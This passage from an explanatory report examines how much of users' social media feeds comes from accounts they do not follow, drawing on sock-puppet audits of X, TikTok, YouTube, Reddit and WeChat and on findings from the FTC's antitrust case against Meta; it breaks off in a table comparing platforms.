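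On YouTube, liking videos on a topic raised that topic's share of the feed by 21 points but the share from familiar creators by only 4. The feed became narrower in subject, but most of the extra videos probably came from creators the puppet had never interacted with. On Reddit, joining communities raised the two shares by nearly the same amount, as one would expect if the extra posts came from those communities.

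The researchers also scored the prominence of posts that matched neither the topics nor the sources of a puppet's earlier actions. The average score was 0.29 on YouTube, 0.53 on Reddit and 0.65 on X, so YouTube stayed closest to what the puppets had already done.

Politics on X was an exception. Following accounts on football raised their share of the feed by 6.4 points, but following accounts on elections raised theirs by only 0.7, which could be due to chance. After repeatedly interacting with political posts, the puppets saw less politics than the control accounts did. Habib and colleagues suspected that X was holding political posts back but couldn't tell whether this was deliberate.

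These results describe an earlier version of X's recommendation system, which X has since rewritten. The test accounts were a few days old, and one more like would probably change the feed less for someone who already has years of likes. The study also used twelve accounts for each combination of action and topic, and the researchers analysed only text.

A later audit, *AutoLike* (2025), replaced the fixed script with a program that learns by trial and error. The program finds which actions on a For You page, such as liking or watching, bring more posts on a chosen topic and in a chosen mood, such as sad posts about mental health. This is a better test of how far a user could push a feed towards one subject, deliberately or by accident. However, it measures what the posts are about rather than who they come from, so they could all be from accounts the user doesn't follow.

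### Language models and AI-generated posts

Platforms are adding large language models (LLMs), the kind that chatbots use, to these systems. On Meta's earnings call in early 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as Bekavac and Mayer report. A system that relies on past likes has little data for recommending an unknown account's first video. An LLM could identify the video's subject before anyone has reacted to it and match it to people who like that subject, which would enlarge the pool of strangers' posts that the system can recommend. Whether the out-of-network share then rises still depends on how the system ranks those posts.

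X added a service called Grox to its published code in May 2026. It uses Grok to detect spam and rule violations and to categorize posts. The 2025 files already had a place for 13 Grok labels on each post, including one for political leaning with values such as left, right and neutral. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the code can log how many posts of each kind it has served to each viewer, but this logging is off by default, and nothing in the release uses the label for ranking. If X turned the logging on and the labels were accurate, it could compare the political mix of the posts each viewer sees with the share that comes from outside their network. Outsiders can't check the labels' accuracy because X hasn't published their definitions.

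Zuckerberg expects AI-generated posts to become Meta's third large pool of content. In a two-tower system, retrieval can only find the existing post closest to the user's vector, but a generator could in principle make a new post that is even closer. A shortage of suitable posts would then no longer limit how narrow a feed can become.

How a post was made and how it reached the user are separate facts, and researchers should record both. The account that published the post decides the classification in most cases:

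- If a friend or followed account posts an AI-made video, it is in-network.
- If an account the user doesn't follow posts it and the platform recommends it, it is out-of-network.
- If the platform makes the video for the user and no account publishes it, it belongs in a category of its own.
- If the user asked for the video with a written request, it resembles a search result and is best left out of the feed's total.

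Counting platform-generated videos as out-of-network would mix them with posts by strangers. Suppose a feed has 50 in-network posts, 30 recommended posts by strangers and 20 videos that the platform generated for the user. Strangers' posts make up only 30% of the feed, but the out-of-network share is 50% if the generated videos are included and 37.5% (30 out of 80) if they are left out. If the platform replaced all 30 strangers' posts with generated videos, the share including generated videos would still be 50%, although the user would no longer see anything by a stranger.

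## How the age of a platform and of an account changes the share

Two people can open the same app on the same day, with the same ranking code, and see very different shares of posts from outside their networks. One may have joined last week and have six friends there, while the other joined in 2009 and has 600, many of whom no longer post. Attributing such differences to "age" is ambiguous, because the word can mean how long the platform has existed, how long the user has had an account, or what year it is.

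### Platform age, tenure and date

Let $t$ be the date on which a user opens the feed, $L$ the date the platform launched and $J$ the date the user joined. Then

$$\text{platform age} = t - L, \qquad \text{tenure} = t - J$$

A platform's launch date $L$ never changes, so its age and the calendar date always advance together. Facebook turned 22 in 2026. If its feed changed that year, researchers can't tell from the feed's history whether the cause was the platform's age or something that affected every platform in 2026.

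Account age varies between users of the same platform, so it is easier to study than platform age. However, comparing old accounts with new ones also means comparing different kinds of people. Facebook's first users, for example, were students at Harvard and then at other colleges. Researchers can avoid this by following the same people for years, but then account age and the date advance together, so their effects are hard to separate. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

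A platform's age also affects how long its users have had accounts, because a young platform can't have long-standing users and an old one may have few newcomers. *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), from the agency's lawsuit against Meta, cites testimony by Meta's chief marketing officer, who agreed that Facebook's growth had slowed because it "has simply run out of Americans". Suppose newer users see 30% out-of-network posts and long-standing users see 50%. If long-standing users go from a fifth of all users to four-fifths, the average share rises from 34% to 46%, although neither group's feed has changed.

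### Do older platforms show more from friends?

Users may spend a larger share of their time on friends' content on older platforms. Facebook launched in 2004, Instagram in 2010 and TikTok in the United States in 2018. In figures from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, users spend a larger share of their time on friends' content on Facebook than on Instagram, and a smaller share still on TikTok's Friends tab.

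Facebook, Instagram and TikTok differ in their original design as well as their age. Facebook started as a website for adding friends and seeing their posts. Instagram combined a photo editor with a feed of photos from accounts the user followed, which could belong to friends or strangers. TikTok's main attraction was an algorithm that picked videos by interest. The older the platform, the more its original design centred on friends, so comparing the three can't separate the effect of age from that of design.

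Other platforms don't fit the pattern, and for them the original design is a better guide to the out-of-network share than the launch date. YouTube opened in 2005, a year after Facebook, but has never relied on a network of friends. Snapchat is younger than Instagram and grew out of messages between friends. According to the FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), it launched in 2012 and a year later added Stories, which go to a user's friends and are still among its most popular features. Google+, which Google launched in 2011 and closed in 2019, also centred on friends and family.

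Facebook's history also contradicts the claim, since the in-network share of its feed fell from about 90% in 2021 to about half in 2026. This fall doesn't show that feeds include more posts from strangers as platforms age, because Facebook's design changed too. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Meanwhile, TikTok put more emphasis on friends by adding the Friends tab and prompting users to import their contacts, though a TikTok executive estimated that fewer than 10% do. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that "we have met in the middle, so to speak".

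### Six causes of the change

The court names six causes of the shift from friends' posts to strangers' videos on Facebook and Instagram. Five depend mainly on the calendar date, and one depends mainly on the age of the user's account. None depends directly on the age of the platform.

| Cause | Varies with | Effect on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones spread | Date | People share in group chats, so friends post less |
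| Mobile data gets faster and cheaper | Date | People can watch videos anywhere |
| Recommendation algorithms improve | Date | The system finds strangers' posts that suit the user better |
| Friend lists go stale | Tenure | Friends' posts interest the user less |
| TikTok competes for users | Date | Meta adds Reels |
| Norms turn against public posting | Date | Friends post less |

In 2011, 35% of Americans owned a smartphone, and by 2024 91% did. A phone makes it easy to send a photo to a dozen close friends instead of showing it to 1,000 acquaintances. By 2018, Facebook users were sending 63 messages for every post. Much of the sharing between friends had therefore moved to messages, which a count of what appears in the feed doesn't include.

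Stale friend lists are the only cause that should affect long-standing users more than new ones at any given time. When someone first joins Facebook, their friends there are the people in their life. More than a decade later, the list may consist mostly of old classmates and people they once met at a party. The ranking system is then less likely to predict that the user will react to those people's posts, so strangers' posts can rank above them. The court cites testimony and a 2022 email thread in which Meta executives described many people's friend lists as "stale". These insiders knew the product well, but their opinions don't show how much the out-of-network share rises as an account ages.

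The timing of the changes also suggests that the date matters more than platform age. Instagram added short videos by strangers when it was 10 years old, YouTube brought its version, Shorts, to the United States at about 16, and Facebook added them at 17. Snapchat also copied the format. If platforms made this change at a certain age, they would have made it years apart. Instagram and Facebook aren't independent cases because Meta owns both, but YouTube and Snapchat belong to other companies. All four faced competition from TikTok. In 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok had reduced time on Facebook by 17–26% among users who had downloaded it.

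### When friends' posts run out

Even a ranking system that always puts friends first can't show posts that friends haven't written. A user's inventory is the number of unseen in-network posts available to show them. Suppose the user views $V$ posts, leaving out advertisements, and the inventory is $m$, including posts that arrive while the user is scrolling. If no post appears twice, the number of in-network posts viewed, $I$, can't exceed $m$. The out-of-network share is therefore

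$$S = \frac{V - I}{V} = 1 - \frac{I}{V} \ge 1 - \frac{m}{V}$$

If 40 in-network posts are available and the user views 100 posts, at least 60 must come from outside the network. The share can be higher, because the system may rank some strangers' posts above friends' posts. If there are at least as many in-network posts available as the user views ($m \ge V$), the minimum is zero.

| In-network posts available | Posts viewed | Minimum out-of-network share |
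|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0% |
| 40 | 100 | 60% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 40 | 200 | 80% |

Halving the supply of in-network posts has the same effect on the minimum out-of-network share as doubling the number of posts viewed. The out-of-network share can therefore rise because people scroll for longer, even if their friends post as much as before. The minimum is also higher for someone who checks the app every hour than for someone who views the same number of posts per visit but checks once a week, after more unseen posts have accumulated.

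Figures from the trial give a rough estimate of how many of a user's friends post each day. The court found that about one in 20 active Facebook users shares an original post in the main feed on a given day. The FTC said American users have more than 450 friends on average. If all those friends were active and posted at the average rate, about 22 of them would post each day. Instagram users average 183 connections who follow them back, and one in 30 or 40 people posts to its feed on a given day, so about five of those connections would post each day.

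By this estimate, a Facebook user's friends would supply about four times as many posts as an Instagram user's friends. The court's figures show a similar gap in the feeds, with friends' share roughly three to five times as large on Facebook as on Instagram. Instagram may therefore show less from friends because there are fewer friends' posts to show, not because it is younger. The estimate is crude, since some friends are inactive, others post several times a day, and users of the two apps may view different numbers of posts. It also leaves out Stories. One in six or seven Instagram users posts a Story each day, about five times as many as post to the feed, so counting only feed posts understates how much Instagram users share.

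An internal Instagram presentation warned that "we are running out" of posts from friends and family to show users. The court concluded that Meta "must turn to unconnected content to fill the gap". That conclusion is too strong for Facebook, where the in-network supply also includes posts from joined groups and followed Pages. Someone in several busy groups may have thousands of unseen posts from them that Facebook could show instead. A shortage of friends' posts therefore forces the out-of-network share up only if posts from groups and Pages are scarce too.

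### Changing the mix in experiments

In a test on Facebook, Meta showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time spent on Facebook was virtually unchanged in both groups.

This result may not apply to today's feed. The FTC dates the presentation that reported it to October 2021, and friends and family supplied 57% of views in Meta's first quarterly report that year. If the test's 20% change was relative to that share, it moved the share up or down by about 11 percentage points. In 2026, when friends supply about 20% of views, the same relative change would be about 4 points. Users might also react differently to losing friends' posts now that they see fewer of them.

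The FTC points out that the same presentation also reported that cutting friends' original posts reduced the number of sessions, and that boosting posts friends had reshared increased engagement. Users who visit less often but stay longer each time can spend the same total time on the app, so an unchanged total doesn't mean that the mix of posts made no difference to them.

The second experiment had a much larger effect. Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group. Users with Reels spent about 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. An equivalent experiment on Facebook had similar results.

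Users with Reels spent less time in Instagram's main feed and slightly less on Stories. For every 100 minutes the control group spent on the app, the group with Reels spent 148. Unless time on other parts of the app rose, Reels accounted for at least 48 of those minutes, or 32%. A new feature can lower friends' share of time on the app without much reducing the time users spend on friends' content. If both groups spent 20 minutes on friends' content, friends' share would be 20% without Reels and 13.5% with them.

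The Reels experiment gave users both posts from strangers and a stream of short videos, so it doesn't show that people prefer strangers to friends. To separate the two effects, Meta would have to offer one group short videos by friends and another group short videos by strangers, which would be difficult if friends make so few.

### The FTC's objection and the court's answer

The FTC argued that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting friends' content. In Meta's own research, the second most common complaint, after too many ads, was not seeing posts from enough friends. Meta's ranking algorithms determine how much friends' content users see, and its suggestions of whom to follow affect how many friends they have on the app. The FTC also alleged that in 2018 Meta made Instagram recommend more public figures and fewer of users' real-life friends, to stop Instagram from drawing people away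 from Facebook.

A shift toward posts from public figures whom a user follows could lower friends' share of the feed without raising the out-of-network share, because those posts are also in-network.

The court rejected the FTC's argument for three main reasons. It found that users see less from friends largely because friends post less, and cited an internal Instagram presentation that described the ranking algorithm as an unlikely cause. It gave more weight to what users did in the experiments than to what they said in surveys. It also saw no business reason for Meta to force Reels on people who didn't want them, since Reels carry fewer advertisements and the shift to Reels was reducing Meta's revenue in the short term.

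The FTC quoted another finding from the same Instagram presentation: in experiments, boosting content from friends and family increased time spent, interaction and posting. If people post more when the app shows more from friends, then the ranking system also affects how many friends' posts are available to show. Showing fewer of them today could mean there are fewer to show next year. Friends may be posting less, as the court said, partly because of Meta's choices, as the FTC argued.

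The two sides also disagreed about how much posting had declined. The FTC cited data showing that the total number of sessions in which people posted original content on Facebook was fairly stable from April 2013 to June 2022. If the number of users grew over those years, as it did worldwide, the average user could still have posted less. Inventory depends on how much each user's own friends post, which the total doesn't measure.

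Time spent is a poor measure of what users value. The head of Facebook testified that catching up with friends can take a long time when the feed scatters 10 or 20 of their posts among strangers' posts. Someone who scrolls past 50 strangers' posts to find 10 by friends spends more time on the app but may enjoy it less. The Reels result is harder to explain this way, because users with Reels also came back more often and were less likely to leave. This is strong evidence that many people want Reels, but it doesn't show that they want fewer posts from friends.

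The FTC said on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. The FTC was still seeking a reversal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

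The FTC argues, among other things, that it only had to prove that Meta had a monopoly when it filed the case in 2020, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*. The appeals court could accept this without rejecting the findings about today's feeds. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit supporting the FTC, argues that the trial court had evidence that people moved their time between apps, but not of why they did so.

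### Separating age from design

The studies of new accounts are too short to show how the share changes as friend lists become outdated, which takes years. The Bluesky study tracked users for their first eight weeks, and Bandy and Diakopoulos ran their new Twitter accounts for a month, with no old accounts for comparison.

The out-of-network share may also fall and then rise as an account ages. It starts high because a newcomer with few friends has few friends' posts to see. It could fall as they add friends, then rise again as those friends drift away or stop posting. An average across all users would hide this pattern. On Facebook, newcomers with few friends are too rare to affect the average much. According to the FTC, fewer than 2.1% of users had under ten friends in 2022, so even if their feeds were entirely out-of-network, they would add only about 2 percentage points to the average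 user's share.

Meta could measure the effect of account age directly. The court found that the company knows how long each user has been on Facebook or Instagram and how many friends they have. A table of out-of-network shares by account age and number of friends, for one month and one version of the ranking system, would hold the date and the design constant. It would still compare people who joined in different years, so Meta would also need to track each group over time.

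Another test is to look at users who don't receive a new feature. If friends' share also fell among Instagram users without Reels, their own use of Reels can't have caused that fall. Launches at different times in different places could help separate the effect of a platform's age from that of the date. If the same app reached two similar countries five years apart, researchers could compare feeds in both on the same day, when the design would be the same but the app would have been available five years longer in one country.

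Researchers outside the company could compare a volunteer's long-standing account with a new one that follows the same people and pages. If they viewed both feeds on the same date and in the same design, the main difference would be the account's history. To test whether outdated friend lists affect the share, researchers could randomly choose half of a group of long-standing users and ask them to unfollow people they have lost touch with and add people they now see regularly. If the out-of-network share then fell in that half but not in the other, outdated friend lists would partly explain why long-standing users see so much from strangers.

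## Testing whether out-of-network posts differ from what the user already sees

A long-time Facebook user who unfollowed old classmates and added current friends might see fewer posts from strangers, but the feed could become either more or less varied. Finding out which requires a second measurement that compares each post, whether from a followed account or a stranger, with what the user already sees.

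### Combining the two measurements

The second measurement has four steps:

1. Build a profile of what the user already sees or engages with, such as the subjects of the posts they clicked on last month.
2. Choose a distance, which is a rule for how far a post lies from that profile in political slant, topic or source.
3. Set a threshold beyond which a post counts as different.
4. Classify every post in a later sample of the feed as similar or different, whether or not the user follows its author.

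Let $s$ be the out-of-network share, $d_{\text{out}}$ the fraction of out-of-network posts that differ from the profile, and $d_{\text{in}}$ the fraction of in-network posts that do. The fraction of the whole feed that differs is

$$B = s \times d_{\text{out}} + (1 - s) \times d_{\text{in}}$$

Suppose half of a 100-post feed comes from outside the network, and 20% of those posts and 30% of the in-network posts differ from the profile. Then

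$$B = 0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 25\%$$

Of the 25 different posts, 15 come from accounts the user follows and 10 from strangers. If the out-of-network share rose to 70% and nothing else changed, $B$ would fall to 23%. A higher out-of-network share makes a feed more varied only if $d_{\text{out}}$ is larger than $d_{\text{in}}$.

The formula describes the current feed, so it can't fully predict what would happen without recommendations. If the platform removed the 50 posts from strangers, it might replace them with in-network posts from further down the ranking. If the ranking had placed unfamiliar posts lower, perhaps 40% of the replacements would differ from the profile, and $B$ would rise to 35% instead of 30%.

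### Political, topical and source distance

Researchers usually measure political distance by scoring accounts instead of individual posts. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) labelled a Twitter account left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets of political influencers went to that side. They labelled all other accounts neutral. An account with 75% of those retweets going to the left would therefore be neutral, and so would one that posted only recipes, although a conservative reader might find the first far less familiar.

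Measuring topical distance requires a set of categories or a way to compare content directly. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, used the 60 subject tags that the Chinese messaging and social media app WeChat gives to articles. They counted an article as novel if the user hadn't clicked on anything with the same tag in the previous month. Users had clicked on 12.5 articles on average, so their clicks could typically cover at most 12 or 13 of the 60 subjects. Most subjects would therefore count as novel, even if the user had scrolled past them every day. As a check, they also used a graded score of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier clicks on the tag, so one earlier click halves the score. The results were consistent with those from the simpler rule.

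Creators' own labels are less reliable. *Counting How the Seconds Count* gives the example of two TikTok videos tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food. The researchers instead used an AI model to turn each video's images and sound into a list of 100 numbers, then measured the distance between the lists. Two gaming videos were 28 units apart, while each was 57 or 58 units from a video of a musical event. They also grouped the videos into 100 clusters. In a test, 22 people correctly distinguished same-cluster pairs of videos from random pairs 85% of the time.

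A simple measure of source distance is whether the user has seen the author before. A finer measure, used in the Bluesky study, is the number of steps between the user and the author in the follow graph.

### One feed, four answers

The choice of distance measure and threshold can determine whether recommendations seem to widen or narrow a feed. For example, a user who mostly reads left-wing politics and looks at family photos might have a feed of 100 posts, half of them in-network: 30 left-wing posts, 10 right-wing posts and 10 family photos. The out-of-network half might contain 25 left-wing posts, 5 right-wing posts and 20 woodworking videos, with 10 of these 50 posts coming from accounts the user has seen before.

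| What counts as different | $d_{\text{in}}$ | $d_{\text{out}}$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing politics | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Anything except left-wing politics | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| A subject missing from the user's history | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| An author the user hasn't seen before | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Strangers' posts are more like the user's usual material than followed accounts' posts are by the measure in the first row, but less like it by the other three. Each measure suits a different question. The first is relevant to Pariser's worry about politics, because posts such as woodworking videos can differ from a user's usual material without exposing them to opposing views.

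The result depends as much on the profile as on the distance. If the user had watched one woodworking video last month, the value in the third row would fall to zero under a rule that counts a topic as familiar after any earlier view. A longer history makes almost any feed look more familiar, so two studies can be compared only if their profiles cover similar periods.

### Political recommendations on X in 2024

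The largest audit of politics in out-of-network posts, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used 120 sock puppets on X in the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The puppets were split into four groups of 30. Left-leaning puppets followed ten left-leaning news outlets and four accounts belonging to Democratic candidates or party groups, and right-leaning puppets followed the equivalents on the right. Balanced puppets followed outlets just left and right of centre and both presidential candidates. Neutral puppets followed nobody. None of the puppets clicked, liked or replied.

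The researchers collected 9.79 million tweets from the For You timelines between 2 October and 19 November. The out-of-network share averaged 59% for left-leaning, 56% for right-leaning, 62% for balanced and 100% for neutral puppets.

A chronological feed can't serve as a baseline for strangers' posts because it doesn't contain any, so the researchers used the balanced puppets instead. For every recommended account, they counted appearances per 1,000 tweets, giving less weight to tweets further down the timeline. They then calculated how much more often left-leaning puppets saw the account than balanced puppets did:

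$$a = \left(\frac{E_{\text{left}} + 1}{E_{\text{balanced}} + 1} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

Each $E$ is a group's average weighted count. An account with a count of 5 for left-leaning puppets and 3 for balanced ones has an amplification of 50%. Adding 1 to each count keeps rarely seen accounts from producing enormous ratios.

Left-leaning and right-leaning puppets both saw more of their own side and less of the other. Among the 50 accounts that X recommended most to each group, the amplified ones appeared about 37% more than the baseline for left-leaning puppets and 30% more for right-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account was among those that fell furthest below the baseline for left-leaning puppets.

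This is good evidence that X matched strangers' politics to the accounts a user followed, but it doesn't show that strangers' posts made the feeds narrower. A left-leaning puppet followed only left-leaning sources, so $d_{\text{in}}$ was close to zero by design. If 10% of its recommended posts came from the right, $B$ would be about 6%, while a feed of only followed accounts would have almost no posts from the right. X's recommendations could therefore favour the puppet's side and still supply nearly all the opposing posts it saw. Real users also follow relatives and colleagues, so their $d_{\text{in}}$ is probably higher. The researchers left the comparison between in-network and out-of-network posts to future work.

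The neutral puppets' feeds leaned right. Among the 100 accounts that appeared most in these feeds, right-leaning accounts received 31% of the exposure and left-leaning accounts 21%. So a newcomer with left-wing views would see more content from the opposing side in this default feed than one with right-wing views, although the out-of-network share would be 100% for both.

### Follow networks and the algorithm in 2022

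*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2026) used each account as its own baseline. Before the 2022 midterm elections, the researchers started 20 automated Twitter accounts, each following one Senate candidate. Half then followed people retweeted by accounts they already followed, and half followed Twitter's suggestions. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, the researchers recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's algorithmic and chronological feeds. They analysed 18 of the accounts and about 90,500 tweets.

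The researchers scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaged the scores. In their statistical model, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved the average 0.12 to the right. Having a right-leaning instead of a left-leaning follow network moved it by 1.54, about 13 times as much.

The small difference between the feeds is evidence against a strong partisan effect of Twitter's feed algorithm in 2022. Duskin and colleagues also conclude that the results rebut the filter-bubble idea, because users' preferences matter more than the algorithm. But the small difference doesn't show that preferences matter more, since the accounts had no preferences and half of them built their networks from Twitter's own suggestions.

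The study also compares whole feeds, which may understate how much strangers' posts differ from those of followed accounts. If half the algorithmic feed was out-of-network and the other half had the same slant as the chronological feed, strangers were on average 0.24 to the right of followed accounts. A shift in that direction could raise $d_{\text{out}}$ for left-leaning users and lower it for right-leaning ones.

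For left-leaning accounts, some of the shift may have come from seeing less politics. Election-related tweets made up 30.5% of their chronological feeds but 24.9% of their algorithmic feeds, and non-political authors pull the average towards zero. The average also doesn't show how mixed a feed is, since a feed split evenly between authors at −1 and 1 has the same average as a feed of neutral authors.

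A rightward shift also appears in data from real users. Efstratiou and colleagues studied Twitter in February 2023, using the political mix of the accounts each participant followed to predict how many accounts of each leaning would appear. In the algorithmic feed, right-leaning accounts appeared more often than predicted and left-leaning ones less often.

The algorithm had a small effect in 2022 but amplified each side's own voices in 2024. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Duskin and colleagues compared two feeds for the same account, while the 2024 audit compared puppets that followed different people. X used those follows to choose strangers' posts, so the 2024 amplification is an effect of the follow network. X's algorithm also changed between the two elections, and we can't tell from these studies how much of the remaining difference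 comes from that change.

### Accounts that Twitter suggested following

Recommendations can also change the network itself. Duskin and colleagues (2024) compared networks grown from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions with networks grown from contacts' retweets. They also looked at 928 real users who followed the same Senate candidates. The table shows how many of the followed accounts leaned towards the starting candidate's party.

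| Starting candidate | Twitter's suggestions | Real followers | Contacts' retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 40.5% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Republican | 19.6% | 42.5% | 78.9% |

Twitter's suggestions produced the least one-sided networks, especially for accounts that began by following a Republican. Once a user follows a suggested account, its posts count as in-network, so suggestions like these could raise $d_{\text{in}}$ without changing the recommended posts in the feed.

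A network can be less one-sided without containing more opponents. Duskin and colleagues also report an index of ties across party lines, but for the Republican-seeded accounts, its values match the table only if neutral accounts are counted as the other side. Some of the apparent diversity may therefore come from accounts that seldom discuss politics. The groups were also small, with at most five automated accounts each, and a few random early choices could have shaped a whole network.

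Whether the suggestions created echo chambers depends on the definition. The suggested accounts were more likely to follow one another than the retweeted accounts were, and some researchers treat such tightly connected groups as echo chambers. But the networks of suggested accounts were the least like echo chambers when judged by their political make-up.

### Friends' articles and an algorithm's on WeChat

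The closest test of $d_{\text{out}}$ against $d_{\text{in}}$ is a randomized experiment that Huang and colleagues ran on WeChat's Top Stories page in January 2022. They divided 2.14 million users into three groups of almost equal size for two weeks. One group received articles that an algorithm had picked, excluding anything the user's contacts had shared. The other two received articles that contacts had shared, with the contacts' names visible to one group and hidden from the other.

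When names were hidden, contacts' articles were about 1.3% more likely than the algorithm's to have a tag that was missing from the user's recent clicks. The true gap is probably larger, because the page switched to the algorithm's picks whenever contacts' articles ran out. By this measure of novelty, $d_{\text{in}}$ was higher than $d_{\text{out}}$, so replacing contacts' articles with the algorithm's would slightly narrow what users saw.

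Clicks showed the opposite pattern. The articles users opened were about 2.8% more likely to be novel in the algorithm's group than in the group with contacts' names hidden. Showing the names raised the novelty of opened articles by only 0.7%.

An algorithm can show a user fewer novel articles than friends do and still increase the share of clicks that go to novel articles, if it picks ones that suit the user better. Suppose friends share 1,000 articles, of which 300 are novel. If the user clicks on 5% of the novel articles and 10% of the rest, 15 of 85 clicks (18%) go to novel articles. Now suppose an algorithm also shows 1,000 articles, of which only 250 are novel, but the user clicks on 8% of those and still clicks on 10% of the rest. Then 20 of 95 clicks (21%) go to novel articles.

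Huang and colleagues argue that their results challenge concerns about filter bubbles. The clicks support this, but the algorithm slightly narrowed the selection that the page showed users. The study also measured broad subjects, so articles supporting and attacking the user's party could carry the same tag.

On WeChat, contacts supplied more variety than the algorithm, while on Twitter, following the people whom contacts retweeted produced the most one-sided networks. The WeChat study measured variety in subjects and the Twitter study measured party leaning, and friends who share a user's politics may still have different hobbies. The Twitter accounts also began by following a politician and added others through retweets for weeks, so an early lean could grow, whereas WeChat users received articles from contacts they already had.

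### Known interests on TikTok

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* calculated the exploit fraction from the viewing histories that Zannettou and colleagues had collected. It labelled a video "exploit" if any of several tests linked it to the user's past behaviour. For example, the video might share a hashtag with one the user had recently liked, or come from a creator the user already followed. Between 30% and 50% of the first 1,000 videos were labelled "exploit".

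The other 50–70% were not necessarily new to the user. The tests can miss a video with no hashtags even if it closely resembles the last ten the user watched. The rule about creators causes the opposite error, because it counts a cooking video by a followed comedian as "exploit" even if the user has never watched a cooking video. These histories also end in early 2022, so the estimate describes an older version of TikTok.

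Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that such results can quickly become outdated. They repeated several earlier sock-puppet audits in January and February 2025. Earlier researchers had identified following and liking as the main drivers of personalization. In the new tests, watching a video affected personalization most, and the effect grew when the puppet watched for longer or more than once.

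This conflict may come partly from the interface. Following didn't seem to work on TikTok's website in 2025, even for ordinary accounts, and TikTok's records suggested that the system had ignored some of the puppets' likes and follows. Mosnar and colleagues also found that changing only the evaluation metric could produce completely different results from the same tests.

### Narrow days within a varied half-year

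How long viewing is tracked can change the result as much as the metric does. *Counting How the Seconds Count* sorted the videos in 100 TikTok users' viewing histories into the 100 clusters described above. On an average day, TikTok showed a user videos from about 52 clusters, but the user spent half of their viewing time on five of them. Over about six months, the top five clusters accounted for about a fifth of the median user's viewing time.

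The difference arises because, on average, four of a user's top five clusters changed from one day to the next. The researchers call the short-term pattern "micro-bubbles". An audit of a single day would therefore find a narrow feed, even if the same feed was varied over half a year.

Some of the daily concentration is due to chance. Users watched an average of 332 videos a day. If these were spread at random across 100 equally common clusters, the busiest five would contain about 11% of them. A few long videos could also put a cluster in the top five one day, only for it to drop out the next. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 50%, but it could explain some of the turnover.

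A profile built from yesterday's viewing would make today's feed look more novel than one built from the past six months. Both are valid, but a study of filter bubbles needs a period that fits the harm it is investigating. For example, a teenager who watches only extreme dieting videos for one evening may be harmed even if the next day's feed is about football.

Novelty also seemed to make sessions slightly more enjoyable. In a separate test, 68 users rated content quality higher for ten-minute sessions that differed more from their viewing history. The link was weak, and the researchers didn't assign people to more or less familiar sessions, so something else about the sessions could explain it.

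### Leaving a topic

Users can try to steer their feed away from a topic they no longer want. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TikTok's phone app with three topics. Automated accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, watching only those on the topic. The researchers then copied each account's viewing history into new accounts. Some of these skipped videos on the topic, and others marked them "Not Interested". After another 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic.

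The accounts didn't follow anyone, so the out-of-network share stayed at 100%, but the topic's share of the feed changed a lot. The last two columns count "relapses", meaning runs in which an account that resumed watching videos on the topic received significantly more of them than one that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Share for an account that skipped everything | Share after watching the topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
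|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Skipping videos on a topic and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced how often the topic appeared. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that used "Not Interested". But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video. Real users also have many interests and are less persistent than a program that rejects every video on a topic.

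The relapses show that TikTok responds quickly when an account starts or stops watching a topic. They don't show that users were trapped, because a relapse could occur only after an account started watching the topic again. The quick response helps people whose interests have changed, but it is a problem for someone trying to stop gambling who watches one betting video in a weak moment.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, compared how readily three Chinese video platforms respond to changes in a user's habits. They trained AI agents to imitate the viewing habits of two real people, A and B. After 800 videos on new Bilibili accounts, the number of categories in a run of 50 videos had fallen by about 20% for agent A and 40% for agent B.

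For the test of escape, each agent watched 400 videos with its usual habits and another 400 with those habits reversed, lingering on what it would have skipped. The researchers then compared the mix of categories in the two halves. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are category $i$'s shares of the first and second halves, and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the escape score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

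The score is 0 if the mix stays the same and 1 if the halves have no categories in common. A feed that went from all comedy to half comedy and half music would score 0.31.

| Platform | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
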